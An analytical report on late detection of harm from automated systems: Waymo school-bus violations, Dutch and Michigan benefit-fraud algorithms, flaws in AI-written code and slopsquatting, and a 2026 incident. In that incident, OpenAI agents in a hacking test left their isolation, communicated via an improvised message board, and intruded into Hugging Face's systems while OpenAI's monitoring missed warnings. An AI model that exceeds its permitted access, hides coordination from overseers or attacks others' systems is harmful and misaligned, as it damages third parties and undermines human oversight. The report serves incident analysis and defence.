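Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In January, after more violations, he repeated the claim and said that the cars safely navigated thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide.

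Blad cites state directors of pupil transport, who estimated from a survey that people break this law 42 million times a year. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of the citations that Austin's district had mailed since August. Comparing Waymo with other vehicles also requires its share of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. If that share was 1%, Waymo's cars broke the law less often per encounter than other vehicles, but if it was 0.1%, they broke it nearly three times as often.

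The figure of thousands of encounters a week is not a suitable denominator for a violation rate, because it covers every city where Waymo operates, while the published violations come mainly from two districts that looked for them. Dividing Austin's violations by national encounters would make the rate look far too low. The Los Angeles district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, but that is reassuring only if someone there was recording violations.

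Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers in general. From the district's point of view, though, Waymo was a repeat offender, because the same software runs in every car and one error can recur across the fleet until the company corrects it. When a district fines a parent for passing a bus, it can hope that the parent will learn from it. School Transportation News reports that Austin's annual violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 to a little over 7,000 after the district began working with its current camera company in 2024, a drop the transport director credited to fewer repeat offenders.

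Waymo is best placed to count its cars' encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked how many times each vehicle had encountered one and how Waymo first learned of each incident. But a count based on the cars' classifications could leave out the encounters that went wrong. On 12 January, the remote worker answered that this was not a school bus with active signals. If Waymo counted encounters from such answers, that one would be missing from both the violations and the total.

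Together, the school district and Waymo could calculate a violation rate that neither could calculate alone. The district could supply the time and place of each stop its buses made, and Waymo could search its location records for cars nearby. The total would then include every encounter, whether or not the software had recognised the bus. Staff could check a random sample against video from both sides, including encounters in which the car waited correctly. This would take more work than reviewing the violations alone.

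### A federal reporting rule for crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 already requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. As amended in June 2025, it gives a company five days to report a crash in which, for example, someone died, went to hospital or was struck while walking or cycling. Less serious crashes of driverless vehicles go into a monthly report if they are likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything meets none of these conditions, even if children are nearby.

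On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA had opened an investigation by 29 January. By contrast, it took 25 days to open one into the Atlanta incident, and did so only because somebody had filmed the incident and a television station had broadcast the video.

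The division comes from American driving law. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states regulate drivers, Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad. When software drives the car, an illegal manoeuvre may also be a vehicle defect, but the evidence is still a traffic ticket, and Austin's tickets went to the company, not the federal regulator.

Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand evidence that the order does not cover. In December it requested video of incidents "not reportable under the SGO", covering at least 30 seconds before and after each possible violation. The public may never see the replies. The published copy of Waymo's answers about the Santa Monica crash has a blank space where the company was to explain how its cars' approach to school zones varies by location.

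## Automated benefit-fraud decisions: harm first visible in complaints and appeals

People wrongly accused of fraud by a benefits agency usually learn of it quickly and have a right to object. The agency can therefore detect its mistakes through its own appeals desk and correct them. People in the Netherlands and Michigan did object, but the authorities still took years to find out how many of their accusations were wrong.

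### What the Dutch algorithm did, and what officials did

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from Benefits, a department of the tax office. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, the department began checking more applications before it paid. A risk-classification model selected applications for staff to examine by hand. It learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

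One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations. According to the authority's decision, the indicator was in use at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

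Officials used the model to select parents for checks, but they decided themselves what a parent had to repay. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the department could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error, but the department chose an "all or nothing" rule. A parent who had missed a signature or had not paid their full contribution to childcare costs could lose a whole year's allowance. Some had to repay up to 25 times their contribution.

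Between 2012 and 2019 officials also labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found 94% of these labels unjustified by the standards of 2020, though the inquiry's report does not give the sample size. The 94% includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parent what it was, so it is not the share of people proved innocent.

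The best-known group of cases, CAF 11, began with two reports from municipal health inspectors about a childminding agency, not with the model. In April 2014 officials decided to stop payments to about 302 parents who used the agency. Investigators visited the agency only the following month, and the authorities then concluded there was no evidence of fraud there.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes nearly 35,000 parents as wrongly accused in a scandal over an algorithm. The parliamentary inquiry did not examine risk profiles, so its findings cannot show how many of those parents the model selected. A fair model would have spread the checks differently, but the parents it selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

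### Michigan's computer made the accusation itself

In October 2013, the Michigan unemployment agency's $47 million system, MiDAS, began issuing fraud findings and penalties without human review. It also searched six years of earlier claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. People had to pay penalties of four times the disputed amount, and the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds, Government Technology reports. The software produced the false accusations, though officials were responsible for letting it run unchecked and for the harsh collection.

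The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. It later reviewed the unappealed cases, which involved 49,910 people, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total number of reversals.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
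|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review, in which the agency rejected 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Both rates measure errors in findings of fraud, not of overpayment. In most of the cases reversed in the final review, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat.

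In other cases the agency had misread employers' wage reports, which covered a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden their wages, because both months fall in the same quarter.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong 44% of the time, about half the rate for findings made without one. This does not prove that the investigators halved the error rate, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

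### How long recognition and action took

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|
| First wrongful decisions | All-or-nothing rule from 2009; CAF 11 in April 2014 | October 2013 |
| First complaints or appeals | Press and parliament in 2010; letters to a minister in December 2013 | Not dated in the agency's review |
| First official finding | Court ruling in March 2017; ombudsman's report in August 2017 | State review in December 2016 |
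| End of use | Nationality indicator in October 2018; all-or-nothing rule in December 2019 | August 2015 |
| Compensation | From December 2019 | Refunds of $20.8 million under way in August 2017 |

The CAF 11 parents struggled to get anyone to listen. Their lawyer, Ms González Pérez, approached the National Ombudsman, who sent her to the tax office's complaints department. She returned in March 2016 and he sent her back. He did not open an investigation until November.

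In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the department had broken the rules when it stopped the payments. Within a week an internal adviser, Ms Palmen, recommended compensation. Managers followed neither her advice nor the ombudsman's similar recommendation that August. By 24 December 2019, 280 of 287 parents had received compensation. The detection delay was about five years and eight months, and nearly half of it came after Palmen had recognised the harm.

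Ministers at first regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. An official advisory committee later identified another 1,800 parents who might be eligible for compensation, according to NL Times' *1,800 parents maybe eligible for compensation over halted childcare allowances*. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By December 2021, about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). Many victims were still waiting for effective compensation in early 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

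In Michigan, the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings 16 months before it published an error rate. Outsiders had already recognised the problem. Bridge Michigan reports that one of them, Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who exposed flaws in MiDAS, became the agency's director in 2019. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to keep the reforms it had already made.

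### Why the agencies' own figures looked good

The Dutch department received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum by reducing incorrect awards. Money withheld from an honest parent counted toward this target as much as money withheld from a fraudster. The target also weakened the objections process, which was the department's best means of detecting harm. In late 2018 managers moved staff from handling objections to monitoring claims, and then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

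In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, while 62,784 went uncontested. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have overturned only about 7% of the agency's fraud findings. The other 93% stayed on record as fraud until the agency reviewed them.

The Dutch department had a check on its accuracy, but the check relied on the same rules. In a presentation prepared for the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, officials reported that 87% of another group of parents, known as De Parel, had no entitlement even after the department had assessed their objections. Some of these parents may have had no valid claim. But the department did not handle objections independently of the original decision, so the figure was weak evidence that its decisions were fair.

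Even rulings by independent judges could give false reassurance. In 2012 Wiebes's predecessor, Frans Weekers, wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions in one case, but he gave up after the Council of State upheld full repayment. The court changed its position only in October 2019. Until then, a parent's lost appeal appeared to confirm that the policy was sound, although the judges had tested only whether officials had applied the law as the court then read it.

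### If 5% appeal and 80% of them win

Suppose an agency accuses 10,000 people of fraud, 500 appeal, and 400 win. Only 4% of all the accusations have been overturned, but 80% of the contested ones have, so the agency and its critics can each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

Neither figure is the error rate. If the judges decided every appeal correctly, 400 accusations were wrong and 100 were right. Nothing is known about the other 9,500, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

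To narrow the range, the agency needs to know who appeals. Let p be the share of all accused people who are innocent, and suppose an innocent person is k times as likely to appeal as a guilty one. Four appeals succeed for every one that fails, so

k × p/(1 − p) = 4

| Innocent people's likelihood of appealing, relative to guilty people | Innocent among all accused | Innocent among those who did not appeal |
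|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% | 89% |
| Equally likely | 80% | 80% |
| 4 times as likely | 50% | 48% |
| 36 times as likely | 10% | 6% |

Innocent people have more reason to appeal, which suggests a k above 1. But they may not understand the letter, may not be able to afford a lawyer, or may fear making things worse. In the Netherlands, the people labelled as acting with malice or gross negligence often had the lowest incomes and largest debts, and were probably less able to fight the label. Such self-selection distorts all passive surveillance, including public incident databases.

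Michigan's review is valuable because it covers people who had not contested the findings against them and so are missing from appeal statistics. Seventy percent of those findings were wrong.

### Making appeals an early warning

A small random review would have exposed the problem in Michigan much sooner. At the eventual reversal rate of 85%, a reviewer who checked 20 uncontested findings made by the computer alone would probably have found about 17 errors, and the chance of finding ten or fewer was about 1 in 4,000. The reviewer would have had to contact the claimants, because appeal hearings often bring out facts the agency did not have.

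Appeal results must also reach somebody who can change the system. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry ran the benefit and the social affairs ministry made the policy. Finance officials proposed reclaiming only unpaid contributions, and Wiebes agreed to telephone the social affairs minister if that ministry refused. It refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he never made the call.

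Recording why each appeal succeeded would help the system's owner find faults. According to Government Technology, judges' rulings and internal records in Michigan pointed to faults in the data MiDAS used. Such a fault is harder to dismiss in a monthly count of similar rulings than in a single ruling.

The owner would also need a baseline. In the year to September 2016, after the automatic findings had ended, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they reviewed, so a high success rate on appeal was not unusual in itself. Comparing automated findings with those made by staff, and with findings from before October 2013, would have been more informative.

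Telling people that software was involved would help them and their lawyers ask better questions. A Dutch parent could dispute a missing signature without knowing that a model had selected the application. In April 2017, somebody told the data protection authority that they suspected the tax office of selecting people by nationality. The tax office denied it that July and corrected its answer only in April 2019. A notice on each decision would have made the denial harder to sustain. But one applicant cannot see how the model treated everyone else, so the authority would still have needed the tax office's data to establish discrimination.

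### Amsterdam's test on live applications

Amsterdam looked for such errors itself instead of waiting for complaints. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics to predict which needed investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The Pulitzer Center article, a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tested it.

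In May 2022, an early version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. After the developers reweighted applicants in the training data, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

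In 2023, the city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, which caseworkers also assessed. Smart Check flagged more people than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned, but in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the model's end date, and the responsible city official announced in November that he had stopped the pilot.

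The pilot compared the model with caseworkers on a known set of applications, so the city could evaluate it without waiting for appeals. The pilot was less suited to measuring small biases. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. If it were 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, as in the early test, the rate for men would be 11.4%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the bias could appear to change direction by chance. The model's failure to outperform caseworkers was a stronger reason to stop, since the city had built it to improve on them.

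Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants, before returning to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. During development, the city had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

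## Software written with AI: faults found later as security flaws

People accused of benefit fraud usually know that something has gone wrong, but users of a program with a security flaw may notice nothing until an attacker exploits it. By then, programmers may have edited the faulty code many times or copied it into other programs. Software has an advantage over the earlier cases because programmers already keep a detailed history of their changes. Most use Git, which stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. But when an AI tool wrote the faulty lines, the history often doesn't show it.

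### From a suggestion to a security advisory

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Data Formulator, an open-source tool from Microsoft. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, added a feature that put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query. An attacker could have used that name to insert their own database commands, an attack called SQL injection. The unsafe query stayed in the project for several weeks, until the maintainer reworked the code and removed it. The paper reports no attack that used the flaw.

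They could trace this flaw because Copilot had marked the commit and the code had stayed in one project. The table shows what can happen to the link between a flaw and the AI tool when code moves further. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and an advisory is a public notice of a flaw.

| Step | What the record contains | Does the link to the AI tool survive? |
|---|---|---|
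| Suggestion | The request and reply, if the tool's vendor keeps them | Only in the vendor's logs, unless the tool marks the commit |
| Review | The pull request and reviewers' comments | Usually, if an AI agent opened the request |
| Merge | A commit in the project's main history | Not if the merge drops the mark |
| Release | A numbered version for others to install | Only in the project's history |
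| Reuse | A dependency on the original package, or a new commit containing a copy | Yes for a dependency, usually not for a copy |
| Discovery | An advisory, sometimes with a link to the fix | Only if somebody can trace the fix to a marked commit |

Flaws are hardest to attribute when code is copied. If a programmer pastes the Data Formulator query into another program, Git records that programmer as the author there, and a later search for the flaw's origin stops at the paste. The fix to Data Formulator doesn't reach the copy either. A project that instead installs Data Formulator as a package can install the corrected version, and its maintainers can look up the original history.

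### What an authorship mark contains

The mark an AI coding tool leaves on a commit may be the email address of a bot account, a suffix on the author's name, or a line in the commit message that lists the tool as a co-author. It identifies the tool, but usually not the prompt, the lines the tool wrote or the changes the programmer made afterwards. Some tools leave only a settings file in the project, which suggests that somebody used the tool but doesn't show which code they used it for.

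*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. In its October 2025 data, it found 850,157 commits with a mark from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for the agent's bot account, the signal most studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one, which can erase the mark. Another dataset contains 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with Codex's mark. Maintainers will have rejected some of those pull requests, but rejections can hardly explain so large a gap.

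Other AI-written code never carries a mark. Copilot's suggestions inside the editor leave no trace in the commit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, and some tools let programmers turn marks off. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories with logged AI sessions and found that 117 had no commits that listed an AI author.

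Marks can also overstate AI's role. A commit may list an AI tool as co-author even though a person wrote most of it. Git accepts whatever name an author enters, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that tools' names can match people's. Devin, for example, is both a coding agent and a first name.

### Tracing published flaws back to AI tools

An advisory describes a flaw and the affected versions, but it doesn't normally give the author of the faulty code. Without marks, nobody can divide a count of vulnerabilities between AI tools and people. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from a university security laboratory, uses the marks that survive. Its subject is mainly CVEs, flaws with a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Vibe Security Radar works backwards from the repair:

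1. It collects advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses Git's "blame" function to find the commit that last changed the faulty lines.
3. It checks that earlier commit for marks from 40 AI tools.
4. A language model studies the fix and judges whether the marked commit really introduced the flaw.

By 24 March 2026 the laboratory had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Its method could trace only the 24% of advisories that had a fix, or roughly 11,200. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those and 0.17% of all the advisories scanned.

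Neither percentage is the share of flaws that AI tools introduced. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that for the remaining advisories the team "could not detect AI involvement". He cited OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. Much of its code appears to be AI-written, but most of the traces are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

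Zhao estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, or about 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If 24% of AI-written flaws have a traceable fix and half of those still have a mark, the tracker can find at most 12% of them, or about one in eight. The one-half share is an assumption, and no survey has measured it for vulnerable code. Flaws that never receive an identifier are also missing.

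Tracing can fail even when a mark survives. Git blame identifies whoever last changed a line, who may only have reformatted it. If the flaw is a missing check, the fix adds lines, and there may be no faulty line to trace. This matters for AI agents. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao describes them building features without any authentication, which he calls a design flaw.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 35 in March. There was also much more AI-written code, so the rise doesn't show that the code became more dangerous. Khosravani and Mockus found that AI's share of activity in projects with at least one marked commit grew from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Data from later months would help to separate the two explanations, but Panorama's *Vibe Coding* reported in about September that the tracker's coverage still ended on 24 March.

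### Faults in marked code, and the missing comparison

Researchers can also start from marked commits and look for faults that nobody has reported. Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They checked each file before and after the commit using static analysis, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. They counted a problem only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

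The study found 22,687 security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the total. AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of all the issues tracked, including the far more common maintenance problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. One of those remaining was a web request without a time limit, which Devin added in December 2024.

Many of these security issues are risky patterns that no attacker could currently exploit. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the issues were real. The sample of repositories also leaves out private code, small projects and everything without a mark. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) has similar limits and covers a smaller set of 7,703 files whose authors had credited an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe found no identifiable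 vulnerability in 87.9% of the code.

Neither study shows whether people would have introduced fewer flaws. Liu and colleagues avoided a comparison with unmarked commits because many of those also contain AI-written code. Suppose 2% of AI commits and 1% of human commits contain a flaw, and AI wrote half of the unmarked commits. The unmarked group would then have a flaw rate of 1.5%, and AI would appear 1.33 times as risky as people instead of twice as risky.

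Khosravani and Mockus compared AI commits with human ones, and the results favoured AI. They looked at the commit just before a human bug fix in the same file. For three agents, that earlier commit was an AI commit 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as the agent's share of the project's commits would predict. People also reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones.

Timing may explain much of the first result. Suppose a project has 900 human commits before it adopts an agent and 100 commits afterwards, half of them by the agent, so that the agent's share of all commits is 5%. If 40% of human commits are bug fixes, there are 360 fixes before adoption and 20 after. If the agent's code is as faulty as people's, AI commits will precede only about ten of those 380 fixes, or 2.6%. The ratio of the two shares is then 0.53, because no AI commit could precede the older fixes.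 If the calculation included a project's early history, a ratio well below 1 is weak evidence that AI code is safer.

Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched code that was probably AI-generated with human code and found the AI commits were smaller but needed more follow-up changes. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, as reporting 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code.

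A classifier that recognises AI code from its style could find AI-written code that no longer carries a label identifying it. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied one to commits in 1,000 leading repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Some types of weakness were over-represented in the code it labelled as AI-written. But their benchmark for the classifier paired AI samples with human code from 2008 to 2010, and web applications made up 56% of the AI samples and only 26% of the human ones. A classifier could therefore do well on the benchmark partly by recognising the code's age or subject.

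### Package names that do not exist

Programs usually depend on packages, which are ready-made software that an installer downloads from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) summarises an earlier test of 16 models on 576,000 code samples, in which 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source models were to nonexistent packages.

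When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the mistake is harmless at first, because the installer finds nothing and reports an error. But *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can collect the names that models invent most often and register malicious packages under them. The next person or coding agent to follow the suggestion then installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

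A reviewer can't see the fault by reading the code, since an invented package name may look just like a real one and the same line can become dangerous without being changed. The necessary information is in the package registry, but checking that a package exists works only until an attacker registers the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second check, a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry record.

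Their tool also has to handle legitimate mismatches between import names and package names. For example, a Python program that contains "import cv2" needs a package called opencv-python. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* corrects this kind of error in its earlier versions, which treated the import names of real packages as package names and used lists from 2025. In Raj and Sahu's tests, models invented package names in up to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of prompts designed to make them do so.

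*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found 104 package names that all five of the 2026 models it tested had invented. An attacker could register one of these names and reach users of all five models, but a registry could also reserve all 104 and protect everyone who installs from it. *PackMonitor* checks names earlier, while the model is generating its answer, but it protects only the users of models whose developers adopt it.

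### Four places for a check

| Place | What a check there catches best | How late | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Familiar mistakes visible in a few lines | Seconds | The tool's vendor and the programmer |
| Code review | Code that doesn't fit the rest of the program | Hours or days | The project's maintainers |
| Package registry | Invented names and suspicious new packages | At installation | The registry, or the organisation installing the package |
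| Running service | Overload, gaps in access control and actual attacks | Often weeks or months | The operator, and users if an attacker comes first |

Checks in the editor take little effort because the programmer is still working on the code, but people can't be relied on to make them unaided. Panorama describes a study in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without Copilot, and many failed to notice that their solutions were still insecure. AI coding tools are improving slowly. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that the pass rate in tests by the security company Veracode rose from 56% to 62%. Models got better at avoiding flaws with a recognisable pattern, but not at avoiding those that require following data through a program.

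Review can catch a problem before it spreads. In ArchiveBox, a web archiving tool, Claude Code wrote an error handler that hid failures, and a commit responding to review comments corrected it within hours. By contrast, in Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Agents' security work also needs review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found injection flaws and unsafe file paths among 675 security-related pull requests from AI agents.

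Some faults appear only when a service runs at scale. *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the security company Theori built 28 applications with AI agents and then attacked them. The most common weakness, at 21% of findings, was that requests could exhaust the server's resources. A model can't reliably prevent this without knowing how much traffic to expect, which often isn't in the code. Access-control flaws made up 11% of findings in small applications but 28% in a large rewritten one, where the same rule had to hold across hundreds of functions.

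Theori's scans produced 8,827 detections, of which 434, or about one in 20, remained after the company removed duplicates and built working attacks to confirm the rest. A volunteer maintainer who received the raw list would probably give up on it.

### Whether existing software monitoring is enough

Programmers can repair a flaw without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and advisories, scanners and patches work the same way for both. AI is also making the search for flaws more productive. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* lists AI programs that have found flaws in OpenSSL, Firefox and the Linux kernel. The additional flaws haven't proved unusually dangerous. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people found with AI help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about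 the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall. This rate covers flaws that AI helped to find, so it is weak evidence about flaws that AI wrote.

In the same VulnCheck count, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack on exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and about 23% were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. That median doesn't support Sonatype's figure of under a day as typical. Defenders also have more to repair. Microsoft's largest security release ever, in September 2026, covered about 974 CVEs, according to Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* (2026).

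Automatic repair can't yet handle that load without supervision. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that researchers at the password manager company 1Password had two leading models write 6,080 patches for six known CVEs, and only 26% fully fixed the flaw without side effects. Correct guidance raised the success rate to 65%, but incorrect guidance lowered it to 15.2%.

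A more basic gap is that existing monitoring leads to repairs one program at a time, while an AI tool may repeat the same mistake in many programs. Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. Zhao points out that an attacker who finds one such pattern can search thousands of repositories for it. The patch to Data Formulator protected that program's users, but not users of other projects in which Copilot may have written a similar query. To prevent more of these flaws, the tool's developer has to learn that its model produced this one.

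Projects could help by keeping co-author lines when they squash commits. Registered identifiers for AI agents would make marks harder to fake, but pasted code would still lose them. The AI vendor's logs may then be the only remaining evidence. After an advisory, the vendor could search past suggestions for the vulnerable lines, if it had kept them and its customers' contracts allowed the search.

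## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026: evidence in the target's logs

A coding assistant does harm only when somebody runs the code it wrote, but an AI agent can act directly by browsing websites, running programs or changing records on computers that belong to someone else. The owner of those computers may hold a log of what the agent did there, while the developer may hold a log of the agent's commands and reasoning. In July 2026 both kinds of log existed for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

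The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran internally with some safeguards switched off, so the case is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that, in a later version of the test, the instructions and software from its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It makes little difference to the target, though, whether an intruder came from a test or a product.

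### What Hugging Face recorded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. Its anomaly monitoring uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in security data, and a combination of these warnings revealed the intrusion. The company shut the intruder out, replaced the affected credentials and told the police. It believed that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model was involved, or whether a company hosted the model or the attacker ran an open-weight one.

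A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Many were on other companies' servers, before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face took up to 58 hours from the first leak to contain the intrusion. By then the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and copied four private code repositories.

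Part of that delay came after the first warnings. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems had produced signals, but the company did not raise their priority or connect them quickly enough. The intrusion also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's own logs were not enough to reconstruct the attack. The company recovered more logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, and matched them to its own. A plain text search found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs, according to noze, because the traffic was encoded. Language models helped decode it and cut the analysis from days to hours. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its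 own servers.

### What OpenAI's monitoring had recorded

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. It describes several occasions on which staff or monitoring tools had noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
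| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
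| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | They contacted Hugging Face and linked the two investigations |

The report lists no alert between 11 and 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the intrusion.

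The companies had to compare records to establish the link. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. The investigations were linked about nine days after the first leak and four days after Hugging Face went public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June alert was probably easy to dismiss because a hacking test is supposed to generate suspicious activity. Even after the July repair, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. OpenAI also monitored models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but focused on its staff's use of coding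 agents rather than on research runs such as this test.

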